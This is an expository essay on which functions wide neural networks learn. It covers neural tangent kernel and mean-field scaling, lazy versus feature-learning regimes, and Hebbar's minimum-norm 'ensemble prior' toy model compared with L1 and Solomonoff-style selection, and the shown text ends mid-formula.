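# Smooth, ensemble-like solutions in wide neural networks, and when training finds sharp ones

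## The claim and the terms needed to state it

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes a list of d numbers as input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, and passes it through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, adds a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The last layer computes the prediction as a weighted sum of the final neurons' outputs. The width N of a network is the number of neurons in a hidden layer, which is a layer between the input and the output.

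A feature is a function of the input that the network computes at an intermediate step, such as the activation of one neuron, and that later layers combine. *Sometimes less is more* (2026), a study of networks trained on noisy parities, defines it similarly, as a function from the input to a single number that marks whether some attribute is present. Researchers in the field use the term more loosely. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier work lacked a general and rigorous definition and so relied on partly artificial datasets in which the features are easy to identify.

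Training sets the weights. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, break a learning system into four parts: an architecture, a dataset of n examples, an objective that measures how badly the network does on them (the loss, L), and a learning rule. The usual rule is gradient descent. It starts from random weights θ and repeats the step

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ),

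which moves every weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss fastest; η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Training is unregularised if L measures only the error on the examples, with no added penalty for, say, large weights. A network that fits every training example exactly interpolates the data.

### Four points and the functions that fit them

XOR, or "exclusive or", records whether two inputs differ. If each input is +1 or −1, the four possible pairs are the corners of a square, and each corner's label is the product of its coordinates: +1 for (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and −1 for the other two. The classical perceptron, a network with no hidden layer, cannot express XOR. *Beyond expressiveness in pairwise and higher-order models* (Rommens, Traversa and colleagues, 2026) gives a short argument that rules out a much broader class of functions, those that are the sum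 of one part that depends only on the first input and another that depends only on the second. The values of any such function on one diagonal of the square must add up to the same total as its values on the other, but the XOR labels add up to 2 on one diagonal and −2 on the other.

Two hidden neurons are enough. Let one compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and the other ReLU(−x₁ − x₂). Their sum is |x₁ + x₂|, so the network

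f(x) = |x₁ + x₂| − 1

gives the right label at all four corners. But so does g(x) = 1 − |x₁ − x₂|, which also takes two neurons. Both interpolate, both have zero loss, and at the centre of the square f gives −1 while g gives +1. Nothing in the four labels favours one over the other.

With more inputs, far more functions can fit the training data. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, trained networks on yes-or-no functions of seven-bit inputs. They labelled 64 of the 128 possible inputs, which leaves 2⁶⁴ functions, about 2 × 10¹⁹, that agree with every label. A learner that picks one of these at random does no better than chance on the other 64 inputs. The trained networks did far better than chance when the target function was simple by the paper's measure. So something besides the data narrows the choice. It is usually called inductive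 bias, and it comes from the architecture, the initial weights and the learning rule together.

Even with the same architecture and data, the starting weights and the training procedure can greatly affect a network's accuracy on new examples. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, and varied only the scale of the random starting weights. With plain gradient descent on small batches of examples and a low learning rate, every version reached more than 99.5% accuracy on the training pictures. On new pictures, accuracy ranged from 85.0% at the smallest starting scale to 58.6% at the largest. Training for 5,000 passes through the data hardly changed this spread. A well-tuned standard recipe, with a higher learning rate, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and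 altered copies of the pictures, removed the spread and reached 94.2%. A claim about unregularised training applies to the first sort of procedure and may not carry over to the second.

### Smooth, ensemble-like, simple to describe

People who ask which function training finds tend to run three properties together.

A function is smooth if small changes to its input change its output only a little, and sharp if small changes to some inputs change the output abruptly. (The term "sharp minimum" instead describes the loss as a function of the weights.) The plain product x₁x₂ and the product of the signs of x₁ and x₂ both fit the four XOR points, but the first is smooth and the second is sharp. When the input moves from (0.1, 0.1) to (−0.1, 0.1), the plain product goes from 0.01 to −0.01, while the product of signs jumps from 1 to −1.

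A function is simple to describe if a short program or formula computes it, which has little to do with whether it is smooth. The standard example of a function that is simple but not smooth is sparse parity, the product of k chosen coordinates out of d, where every coordinate is +1 or −1. XOR is the case k = 2. The smallest change to such an input is to flip one coordinate, and flipping any of the k chosen ones reverses the label, so parity is as sharp as a function of k inputs can be. Yet "multiply these coordinates together" describes it completely. A table of its values has 2ᵏ rows, but Rommens and colleagues note that the length in bits of a program that computes it grows only like log k. They also prove that parity cannot be broken into a sum of simpler functions that each leave out one of the k inputs.

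The third property concerns how a network computes its function. An ensemble-like predictor sums many weak features, none of which need fit the data alone. Average the two XOR solutions from above:

h(x) = ½(|x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂|).

This still fits all four points. It uses four neurons, none of which reproduces the labels alone, and it is gentler than either of the two functions it combines, with a value of 0 at the centre and a steepest slope of 1 instead of √2. Now suppose there are thousands of neurons with random weights, and training chooses only how much each contributes to the sum. The kinks of single neurons become too slight to notice and the result looks smooth, but writing it down requires listing thousands of random numbers. The simplest such sum is a weighted total of m inputs, with random weights stored to b bits each. Rommens and colleagues put the length of its description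 at about b × m bits, and for nearly every draw of the weights, no description is much shorter.

One complication is that an ensemble can be sharp. If the training set includes every corner of the cube, a sum of weak features that interpolates it is exactly parity on those corners, however many neurons it uses. Another is that the function no longer depends on individual neurons in the limit of infinite width. If training changes only the weighting of features, the function is then given by a fixed formula for the similarity of two inputs, applied to the n training examples. For large N, this description takes far fewer bits than a list of N random neurons, but it still has to include the training data, which the rule "multiply these coordinates" does not.

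### Hebbar's claim and its status

In *Infinite-width MLPs as an "ensemble prior"*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 12 May 2023, Vivek Hebbar argued that training an infinitely wide MLP without regularisation, from the standard random start, yields a smooth, ensemble-like function. This function combines a broad mixture of features, including many that correlate only slightly with the truth. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is the plain kind of network described above, in which every neuron receives the outputs of the whole layer before it. According to Hebbar, sharp solutions appear only if the training data meet certain conditions. The argument assumes that the hidden features stay frozen at their random starting values, so that training only reweights them, and that training finds the weights with the smallest sum of squares among all those that fit the data.

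He contrasted this with Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. It gives every program that might have produced the data a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the program's length in bits. It then discards the programs that contradict an observation and predicts by a weighted vote of the rest. No computer can carry this out in full, but it is a useful ideal. If the true program has K bits, it starts with a weight of 2⁻ᴷ. Each yes-or-no label can cut the weight of the remaining wrong programs by about half, so on the order of K labels are enough for the true program to dominate. Most of the weight is then on a few programs, each of which fits all the data by itself.

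In Hebbar's toy model, the corresponding number of labels grows exponentially with complexity. Let p be the share of features that compute the right answer on every training example, and define their complexity as C = log₂(1/p) bits. When p is small, the right features together contribute more to the prediction than the random ones only if n, the number of labels, exceeds about 2^C. For a 20-bit rule, that means about a million labels instead of about twenty.

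That comparison treats K and C as the same sort of quantity, which they may not be. K is the length of a program, while C measures how rarely a random neuron computes the rule, which depends on the architecture and the distribution the weights are drawn from. A rule could have a short program and still be very rare among random neurons, or have a long program and be common. Hebbar acknowledged that he had pulled the definition of C out of thin air, as a natural way to connect complexity with probability.

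The post came out of work he had done about eleven months earlier in SERI MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. He presented it as a toy model, of interest mostly as a mathematical curiosity, and was unsure whether someone had already published the analysis. He also offered evidence from small experiments with shallow networks on datasets of four points in the plane, where the fitted function grew smoother and more consistent from run to run as he widened the network. He thought the poor use of data was "probably fixable" by other initialisations or regularisation, and noted that researchers already knew of the defect and of ways around it.

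Later theory gives that last guess some support. Vaintrob and Hänni (2026), in *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*, compare two ways of letting the width go to infinity. In the first, the features stay fixed, and earlier results show that learning some parities takes a number of examples that grows faster than any power of d. In the second, which scales the output weights differently, the features can adapt to the data. For networks of fixed depth, they prove that this second limit learns a function from polynomially many examples exactly when a network of polynomial width can compute it to small error. Sparse parities meet this condition, so the obstacle Hebbar described comes from the first way of taking the limit, not from infinite width itself. But the theorem is about a Bayesian learner, which in effect samples networks in proportion to how well they fit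 and how probable they were beforehand, and it does not show that gradient descent would find the same solutions. The bounds also worsen quickly with depth, as Vaintrob acknowledges in *generalization and infinite width*, his informal account of the paper.

### What "simple" measures

Whether wide networks prefer simple functions can depend on how simplicity is measured, because researchers use several measures that rank functions differently. The table applies four of them to two functions of 41 inputs, each +1 or −1: the parity of ten chosen inputs and the majority vote of all 41.

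| Measure | What it counts | Parity of 10 inputs | Majority of 41 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant inputs | inputs that can ever change the output | 10 | 41 |
| Sensitivity | single flips that change the output, averaged over all inputs | 10 | about 5.1 |
| Frequency | how fast the wave-like components of the function oscillate | all weight on products of 10 inputs | about 64% of weight on single inputs |
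| Description length | bits in the shortest program | a short program, plus about 30 bits to name the ten inputs | a short program |

Parity is the simpler function by the first measure, and majority is simpler by the second and third. Sensitivity and frequency agree here because every function on such inputs is a weighted sum of parities, and its average sensitivity equals the average number of variables in those parities, with each parity weighted by its squared coefficient. The average hides how much majority's sensitivity varies between inputs. On roughly three quarters of all inputs, no single flip changes the majority vote, whereas for parity, as *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) notes, the minimum, average and maximum sensitivity are equal.

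Each measure has variants outside such small examples. *SimBa* (2024), a study of reinforcement learning, takes a frequency-weighted average of a network's Fourier coefficients. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) replaces sensitivity with a measure based on the size of the highest derivatives. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) uses description length, adding the bits for the hypothesis to the bits for the data given the hypothesis. A longer rule that fits the data better therefore gives a shorter total description once there are enough examples.

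Description length causes the most confusion, because no program can compute it in general and researchers have to use stand-ins. Mingard and colleagues write a function's values as one long string and apply a Lempel–Ziv measure, which estimates how much the string could be shortened by exploiting repetition. They report that other complexity measures gave similar results on their small functions. That may well hold for most functions, but parity is an exception. *Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?* (2024) scores the parity of five inputs at 45 on such a scale, counts that as high complexity, and predicts that an ordinary network will generalise badly on it, which it does. By program length, however, parity is about as simple as a function can be. The same failure can therefore be cited as evidence that networks prefer simple functions if "simple" refers to the Lempel–Ziv measure,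 or as evidence that they do not if it refers to program length.

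## Why the features of a very wide network can stay fixed during training

Hebbar assumes that the features stay fixed, arguing that in an infinitely wide network the gradients in the early layers are infinitely smaller than those in the last layer, so only the last layer's weights change. We can check how much of this is right by counting powers of N in a small network.

### One gradient step in a network with one hidden layer

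Take the network

f(x) = v₁φ(u₁·x) + … + v_N φ(u_N·x),

where the vector uᵢ holds the incoming weights of neuron i, vᵢ is its outgoing weight and φ is the nonlinear function. The features are the N functions φ(uᵢ·x). The standard initialisation draws each weight at random, with variance 1/d for the incoming weights and 1/N for the outgoing ones. If the coordinates of x are of order 1, so is uᵢ·x, while each vᵢ has a size of about 1/√N. The output is then a sum of N terms of size 1/√N with random signs. They mostly cancel and leave a number of order 1.

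Now take one step of gradient descent on a single example, and let e be the derivative of the loss with respect to the output (for squared error, the prediction minus the label, up to a constant). The two gradients are

∂f/∂vᵢ = φ(uᵢ·x), of order 1,

∂f/∂uᵢ = vᵢφ′(uᵢ·x)x, of order 1/√N.

The step changes each outgoing weight by −ηeφ(uᵢ·x). Together these changes move the output at x by −ηe times the sum of the N terms φ(uᵢ·x)². None of these terms is negative, and their sum grows like N, so the learning rate has to shrink like 1/N to keep a single step from changing a wide network's output too much. With η = η₀/N, each outgoing weight moves by about 1/N, far less than its starting size of 1/√N. The output still moves by an amount that doesn't shrink with N, because all N small changes push it the same way.

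The incoming weights have the same learning rate as the outgoing weights but a gradient √N times smaller, so each incoming weight, and therefore each feature, moves by about N^(−3/2). Multiplying this by the outgoing weight and summing over N neurons gives a change in the output of about 1/N. For N = 10,000, ignoring constants, each feature moves by about a millionth. Together, these movements shift the output by about a ten-thousandth, while the outgoing weights shift it by order 1. Hebbar's statement is therefore exact in the limit for a network with one hidden layer.

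Much of the theory uses a slightly different set-up, known as NTK scaling. It writes the factor 1/√N explicitly in front of the sum, draws each vᵢ with variance 1, and keeps the learning rate the same for all N. The random function at the start has the same distribution as before, but both gradients are now of order 1/√N, so features move by about 1/√N, or one hundredth for N = 10,000. The movement of the features changes the output at x by

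−ηe · (1/N) Σᵢ vᵢ² φ′(uᵢ·x)² |x|².

The outgoing weight vᵢ appears here twice, once in the gradient that moves the feature and once as the weight on that feature in the output. Its sign therefore drops out, and N contributions of size 1/N add up to order 1. If the features moved equally far in random directions, their contributions would mostly cancel, leaving a total of about 1/√N. So the hidden layer can have a finite effect on the output even though each feature's movement vanishes as N grows.

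### The linearised network and its kernel

If the weights move so little that the gradients hardly change, a first-order expansion around the starting weights θ₀ can stand in for the network:

f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀).

This model is linear in the weights but still nonlinear in x. Training it is linear regression, in which the partial derivatives of the output with respect to each weight, taken at the start, play the part of fixed features. The result depends on these derivatives only through their inner products at pairs of inputs, and that inner product is the neural tangent kernel:

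Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀).

For the network above with NTK scaling, it is

Θ(x, x′) = (1/N) Σᵢ φ(uᵢ·x)φ(uᵢ·x′) + (x·x′)(1/N) Σᵢ vᵢ² φ′(uᵢ·x)φ′(uᵢ·x′).

The first term comes from the outgoing weights and the second from the incoming ones. Both are averages over N independently drawn neurons, so by the law of large numbers they settle to fixed values as N grows.

*Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced the kernel Θ and proved that, in fully connected networks of any depth, Θ at random initialization converges to a fixed limit as the layers become infinitely wide. The limit depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the initial weights. In this limit, Θ also stays constant during training, provided that the training signal summed over training stays bounded, as it does for squared error. The proof takes the layers to infinite width one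 after another and assumes a smooth nonlinearity, although the experiments use ReLU.

With squared error and very small steps, the prediction at any input x then follows

df(x)/dt = −(1/n) Σⱼ Θ(x, xⱼ)(f(xⱼ) − yⱼ),

so an error on training example j corrects the prediction at x in proportion to the similarity of the two inputs. If the kernel can tell all n training inputs apart, the function at the end of training is

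f∞(x) = f₀(x) + k(x)ᵀ G⁻¹ (y − y₀).

Here f₀ is the starting function, k(x) lists the n similarities between x and the training inputs, G is the n × n table of similarities among those inputs, y holds the labels, and y₀ holds the starting predictions. This is kernel regression without a penalty, applied to the starting network's errors.

To see how wide a network has to be for its kernel to stay fixed, Jacot and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers on random points in the plane, and plotted the kernel along a circle before training and after 200 steps. With 500 neurons per layer the kernel grew noticeably, and with 10,000 it stayed almost fixed. They also trained networks of width 100, 1,000 and 10,000 on images of handwritten digits, with a target that an infinitely wide network would approach along a straight line in the space of functions. The wider networks stayed closer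 to that line.

### What the hidden layers contribute

Jacot and colleagues point out that each activation changes less as the network gets wider, but the collective change remains significant. They split the limiting kernel into a part from the last layer and a part from the lower layers, and the lower-layer part does not vanish. But they use NTK scaling, whereas Hebbar describes the standard initialisation, for which the hidden layer's contribution vanished in the calculation above.

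Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, analyse the simplest network with a weight matrix between two hidden layers. It is f = VWUx, with no nonlinearity, and training changes only the N × N middle matrix W. With the standard initialisation and a learning rate of 1/N, one step moves each neuron of the second hidden layer by about 1/√N, in proportion to its outgoing weight. The output moves by a finite amount, as it would under gradient descent with a fixed kernel. This change comes entirely from W, so learning in deeper networks is not confined to the last layer. The paper's scaling formula implies that when all layers train, every matrix between two hidden layers contributes at the same order as the output weights, and only the first layer's contribution disappears.

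Hebbar is right that individual gradients in the middle layers are smaller by a factor of √N, where N is the network's width, but doesn't account for how many there are. The kernel at x = x′ is the sum of squared gradients over all weights. The last layer has N weights with gradients of order 1, so it contributes about N. A middle matrix has N² weights with squared gradients of about 1/N, so it also contributes about N. The first layer has only dN weights, where d is the input dimension, and contributes about d. This is roughly d/N of the last layer's contribution, which is negligible only if N is much larger than d. For images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels, a width of 1,000 would not be enough.

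The main idea of the toy model still holds after this correction, because training is still regression on fixed random features. But there are more features. Each weight between two hidden layers adds one, which is the activation entering through that weight multiplied by the sensitivity of the output to the receiving neuron. Hebbar's p, the share of features that compute the right answer, would have to include these products too, and a rule that is rare among neurons may not be equally rare among the products. This matters most for the deep networks he had in mind when he suggested that some last-layer neurons might contain the output of "very intelligent circuits".

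Under NTK scaling, what a wide layer represents as a whole also stays nearly fixed, even though the output, which is itself a combination of neurons, does change. Yang and Hu show this with the feature kernel, the average over neurons of the product of a neuron's activations at two inputs. Training changes this kernel by no more than about 1/√N. Training a new output layer on the network's features gives a result that depends on them only through the kernel, so in the limit pretrained features work no better than random ones. Yang and Hu show that the same holds if the second round of training adjusts the whole network.

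### The scaling decides, not the width alone

A narrow network can keep its features fixed too. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) calls the general case lazy training, in which the model behaves like its linearisation around the starting weights. If any model's output is multiplied by a large constant α, the weights need to move only 1/α times as far to change the prediction by a given amount, and the gradients hardly change over so short a distance. The starting output has to be close to zero, because otherwise α magnifies it and the weights must move far to undo it.

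Simon and colleagues repeated a demonstration of this with 200 ReLU neurons, trained to imitate a three-neuron network on two-dimensional inputs. With an output multiplier of 0.1, the incoming weights grew and clustered around the directions of the three target neurons. But with a multiplier of 30, the weights barely moved, even though the loss fell.

NTK scaling contains such a multiplier. Mean-field scaling divides the sum over neurons by N instead of √N, and raises the learning rate in proportion to N. Since 1/√N = √N · (1/N), a network with NTK scaling is a mean-field network with its output multiplied by √N. Widening it therefore also makes it lazier. Without the multiplier, features move by an amount that does not shrink to zero as N grows. The table gives the order of magnitude of each quantity for one hidden layer after a fixed number of steps.

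| Scaling | Output at the start | Movement of a feature | Output change through outgoing weights | Output change through incoming weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, learning rate η₀/N | 1 | N^(−3/2) | 1 | 1/N |
| NTK | 1 | 1/√N | 1 | 1 |
| Mean-field | 1/√N | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Raising the learning rate under the standard scaling does not achieve the same thing. At a rate of 1/√N, features in the later hidden layers of a deeper network move by a finite amount, but this movement is aligned with the outgoing weights, so the output grows like √N after one step. Yang and Hu therefore divide the output by √N and keep the learning rate constant. The first layer would still hardly move, so they also multiply its gradient by N. They call this the maximal update parametrisation, because every layer changes as much as it can without the network becoming unstable. With one hidden layer, it is equivalent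 to mean-field scaling. In a CIFAR-10 test with two hidden layers, the largest usable learning rate fell like 1/N under the standard scaling and stayed constant under maximal update.

Yang and Hu also prove that if training neither blows up nor stalls as N grows, then either the features of the last hidden layer move by a finite, nonzero amount or the function follows gradient descent with a fixed kernel, but not both. The theorem covers scalings by powers of N, assumes that φ is tanh or a smoothed ReLU, and holds the number of steps fixed as N grows. The result can fail if the number of steps grows with N. Yang and Hu cite a toy model in which a large learning rate takes the network out of the kernel regime after a time that grows with log N.

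*Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the divide between fixed features and feature learning to adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each weight's step by its recent gradients. With these optimisers, networks on the fixed-feature side follow a nonlinear version of kernel descent, and pretraining is still useless for them. *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (2023) finds that maximal update is the only stable scaling of this kind that satisfies its criterion for feature learning throughout training, and extends the result to convolutional networks and transformers.

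### How far practical networks are from the fixed-feature regime

The standard scaling is the default in the PyTorch software library, and its infinite-width limit has fixed features. Yang and Hu stress that this does not contradict the feature learning seen in standard networks of finite width. The features' movement shrinks only as 1/√N, so quadrupling the width halves it, and a higher learning rate or longer training can make up for the reduction.

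Most of the evidence on real networks is indirect. The clearest comes from pretraining, which could not help as it does if features stayed at their random starting values. Yang and Hu tested the role of moving features on Word2Vec, a method that learns a vector for each word so that related words lie close together. In the kernel limit, the vectors remained essentially random. The infinite-width limit with moving features did better on word analogies than both the kernel limit and finite networks, and the finite networks approached its performance as they grew wider. However, these networks were linear, with one hidden layer, and were trained under a scaling chosen to let features move.

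In their review *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) write that in practice "networks often operate far from this limit", meaning the lazy one. They also report that when learning rates and similar settings are tuned on a small network with maximal update scaling, a width of about 500 is often enough for those settings to carry over to a much larger network. That suggests that networks of ordinary size can already be close to the infinite-width limit in which features move. Simon and colleagues add that predictions based on linearised networks often overestimate how many examples a real network needs.

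Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that language models stay close to their linearisation during fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on a new task. If so, the nearly fixed features are those learned in pretraining, and Hebbar's assumption that they are random does not apply.

Whether features stay fixed during fine-tuning also depends on how the network was initialized. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) solves a model in which each input coordinate is multiplied by its own pair of weights. The overall size of the initial weights and their ratio between layers affected whether fine-tuning reused the pretrained features, changed them, or did both. Smaller initial weights in the earlier layer made it possible to do both. The same settings affected accuracy on new examples in image classifiers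 and in transformers trained on modular arithmetic, but those results don't measure how far the features moved.

Jacot and colleagues measured the kernel before and after training and found that it stayed nearly constant at width 10,000, but they trained only briefly on a small problem. Their result does not establish how wide a modern transformer, trained for far longer on far more varied data, would have to be to keep its features fixed.

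## How minimum-norm fitting spreads weight over many features

If training only reweights fixed features, it is linear regression. A very wide network has far more features than examples, so infinitely many weightings fit the labels exactly. Hebbar built his toy model to see how gradient descent divides the weight between features that already compute the right answer and features unrelated to it.

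### The weights that gradient descent finds

The training set has n examples with labels y₁, …, yₙ, each +1 or −1. Each of the N features is also +1 or −1 on every example, so feature i is a list fᵢ of n signs. A share p of the features are perfect, meaning that fᵢ equals the list of labels y. The rest are random, and a separate coin flip sets each of their values. The prediction at x is the sum of wᵢfᵢ(x) over all features, where wᵢ is the weight on feature i, and the weights fit the data if Σᵢ wᵢfᵢ = y.

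Suppose that every weight starts at zero and the loss is the squared error. The gradient for wᵢ is a sum over the examples, in which each term is the error on an example multiplied by the feature's value there. After any number of steps, the weights therefore have the form

wᵢ = a·fᵢ = a₁fᵢ(x₁) + … + aₙfᵢ(xₙ),

with the same n numbers a₁, …, aₙ for every feature. Now take any other weights w + u that also fit. The extra part u changes no prediction on the training set, so Σᵢ uᵢfᵢ = 0, and therefore Σᵢ uᵢwᵢ = a·Σᵢ uᵢfᵢ = 0. The sum of squares of w + u is then the sum for w plus the sum for u, which is larger than the sum for w alone. So gradient descent has found the L2 minimum-norm solution. *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (2017) points out that the same argument covers small random batches, momentum and the conjugate gradient method, because they too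 build their steps only from gradients and earlier positions.

To find a, substitute wᵢ = a·fᵢ into the condition for a fit. This gives Ga = y, where entry (j, k) of the n × n table G is the sum of fᵢ(xⱼ)fᵢ(xₖ) over all features. A perfect feature adds yⱼyₖ to that entry. A random feature adds 1 on the diagonal and a random sign elsewhere, and as N grows the random signs average out. In the limit,

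G = N[p yyᵀ + (1 − p)I],

where I is the identity matrix. Since y·y = n, the solution is a = y / [N(pn + 1 − p)], and the weights are

wᵢ = (fᵢ·y) / [N(pn + 1 − p)].

Each weight is proportional to the feature's correlation with the labels, fᵢ·y. This is n for a perfect feature and typically about √n in size for a random one, where it is a sum of n random ±1 terms. With 10,000 examples, a perfect feature gets about a hundred times the weight of a typical random one.

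What a feature contributes to reproducing the labels is its weight times fᵢ·y, and so grows with the square of fᵢ·y. That square is n² for a perfect feature and averages n for a random one. A perfect feature therefore contributes n times as much as the average random feature, but there are (1 − p)/p random features for each perfect one. Together the perfect features supply a share

s = pn / (pn + 1 − p)

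of the fit. This exceeds one half only if n > (1 − p)/p, which for small p is almost exactly 1/p = 2^C.

For a rule of 20 bits, p is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. With 1,000 examples, the perfect features supply about 0.1% of the fit. They supply half at about a million examples and 90% at ten million. Each doubling of the data lets the network learn rules one bit longer, so even a trillion examples are only enough for rules of about 40 bits. Hebbar therefore expected such a network to generalise poorly on interesting tasks.

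The formula assumes that N is much larger than n. With fewer features, reproducing the labels from the random ones takes larger weights, so they supply less of the minimum-norm fit. If there are 2²⁰ examples and 2²¹ features, two of them perfect, the perfect pair supplies about two thirds of the fit instead of the half the formula gives.

Squared error is not essential either. Classifiers usually train on the logistic loss, for which gradient descent on fixed features converges in direction to the hard-margin support vector machine. Its weights have the smallest norm that gives every prediction the right sign and a size of at least 1. Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues proved in *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes* (2020) that with enough features this solution is usually identical to the minimum-norm fit of the ±1 labels. For independent Gaussian features of equal variance,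 N > 10n ln n + n − 1 is enough, or about 70,000 features for 1,000 examples. In the toy model the two solutions also coincide in the limit of infinite N, because every aⱼ has the same sign as its label.

### Why the fit becomes an ensemble

Splitting a weight of 1 evenly over k features with the same values cuts the sum of squared weights from 1 to 1/k. A fit that uses many mediocre features can therefore have a smaller L2 norm than one that uses a few excellent features.

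Minimum-norm fitting favours partly right features even more than purely random ones. Suppose one feature in 1,024 matches each label with a probability of 60%, and these features make mistakes independently. Each has an average correlation of 0.2 with the labels, and its contribution is proportional to the square of that, 0.04. But there are 1,024 times as many of them as there are perfect features for a 20-bit rule, so together they contribute about 41 times as much as the perfect features. At a million examples they supply about 95% of the fit, while the perfect and the purely random features supply about 2% each. More data does not change the ratio of 41 to 1. The partly right features do no harm in this example because their independent mistakes cancel in the sum, so that they jointly compute the rule, but mistakes shared by many features would not cancel.

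A closely related effect occurs in signal processing. In *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression*, Muthukumar, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2019) consider n evenly spaced training points and a target that equals 1 everywhere. The features are waves of frequency 0, 1, 2 and so on. The wave of frequency 0 is the target itself, but the waves of frequency n, 2n, 3n and so on, called its aliases, also equal 1 at every training point, although they oscillate in between. With N features, N/n of them each fit the data perfectly, and the minimum-L2-norm solution divides the weight equally among them. The true feature therefore gets weight n/N, which shrinks to zero as N grows. The paper describes the signal as "bleeding" into its aliases.

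If the features have different amplitudes A, the true feature keeps a share

A₀² / (A₀² + A₁² + A₂² + …)

of the fit, where A₀ is its own amplitude and the other terms belong to its aliases. The toy model's formula is a special case. The pN identical perfect features act like a single feature with squared amplitude pN, and all the random features together act like one alias with squared amplitude (1 − p)N/n. Substituting these gives s. What p measures is therefore how strongly the network favoured the rule before it saw any data. Muthukumar and colleagues draw the same lesson from their example, that minimum-norm fitting can recover a target only if the weighting of the features favoured it in advance. The survey *A Farewell to the Bias-Variance Tradeoff?* (2021) describes this as a long-known weakness, especially when no direction in the space of features stands out.

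### Two other ways to choose among the same features

Hebbar guessed that the L1 norm would behave very differently but did not work it out. The following comparison is an original calculation, not a published result.

The L1 minimum-norm solution fits the labels with the smallest sum of absolute weights. Because every feature is +1 or −1, no prediction can be larger in magnitude than this sum, so fitting a label of size 1 takes a sum of at least 1. A single feature that matches every label achieves this with a weight of 1. A combination of features can achieve the same sum only if every nonzero term wᵢfᵢ(xⱼ) has the same sign as the label on every example. Features that match every label can therefore have positive weight, features that get every label wrong can have negative weight, and all others get a weight of exactly zero.

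Some random features fit by luck. Each label halves the number that still agree with all of them, so a share 2⁻ⁿ of the random features match all n labels, and another 2⁻ⁿ contradict all of them. The L1 norm does not decide how to divide the weight among the features that qualify. If they share it equally, the perfect ones get

p / [p + (1 − p)2^(1−n)],

which passes one half when n is about C + 1.

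Another method is to discard every feature that gets any label wrong and pick one of the rest at random. The probability of picking a perfect feature is p / [p + (1 − p)2⁻ⁿ], which reaches one half at about n = C. This is a small version of Solomonoff's scheme, with the share of features in place of the weight of programs. For a rule of 20 bits, the table gives the share of the fit that comes from the perfect features or, for the random draw, the probability of picking one.

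| Examples n | L2 minimum norm | L1 minimum norm, equal shares | One fitting feature at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001% | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 0.002% | 33% | 50% |
| 30 | 0.003% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1,048,576 | 50% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 10,000,000 | 90% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

All three columns use the same features in the same proportions, so the exponential scaling in the first column must come from both the rarity of the right features and a rule that gives some weight to almost every feature, however badly it fits. This matters for real networks because training that moves the features can come to act like an L1 rule, and because some theorems about randomly drawn networks resemble the last column.

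The faster rules are fragile, though. If one label is wrong, the feature that computes the true rule misses that example and no longer fits the data alone. With infinitely many features, some random ones still match every label by chance, so L1 gives the true feature no weight and the random draw never picks it. Under L2, the true feature's correlation with the labels only falls from n to n − 2, and its share hardly changes.

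With a finite number of features, L1 does not fail so completely, because usually no random feature fits all the examples and the true rule keeps a large weight. But L1 still handles noise worse than the best interpolating solution. In the 2019 paper, Muthukumar and colleagues show that the L1 solution uses at most n features, which concentrates the noise in them. With 1,000 examples and a million independent Gaussian features, their lower bound on the resulting error is about 3.6% of the noise variance, compared with an error of about 0.1% for the best interpolating solution. They propose first finding the signal with a sparse rule and then spreading the remaining noise thinly over all the features.

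### What the toy model predicts on new inputs

The share s describes how the network fits its training examples. The features contribute differently on a new input, because the random features' values there are also determined by coin flips, unrelated to their values on the training set.

Let r(x) be the answer of the right rule at a new input x, and suppose that the perfect features compute it there too. They contribute s·r(x) to the prediction. The random features contribute a sum with mean zero and a variance equal to the sum of their squared weights,

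(1 − p)n / [N(pn + 1 − p)²].

For fixed n, this vanishes as N grows. In an infinitely wide network of this kind, the prediction is exactly s·r(x), so its sign is right on every new input, however small p is, and only its size is wrong. For the 20-bit rule with 1,000 examples, the network outputs about ±0.001 where the labels are ±1, but a classifier that uses only the sign makes no mistakes.

At finite width, the ratio of the right answer to the random part is about p√(nN). With 1,000 examples and ten million features, about ten of them perfect, the sign is right on only 54% of new inputs. With the same proportion of perfect features, this rises to 83% at a billion features and practically 100% at a hundred billion. By this measure, widening the network helps, and 2^C examples are no longer required.

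The 2020 paper by Muthukumar and colleagues has a published counterpart to this weakness. For independent Gaussian features, they express the error through two quantities. Survival, S, is the fraction of its true coefficient that the right feature keeps, and contamination, K, is the typical size of what all the other features add on a new input. If the true output has variance 1, then

mean squared error = (1 − S)² + K²,

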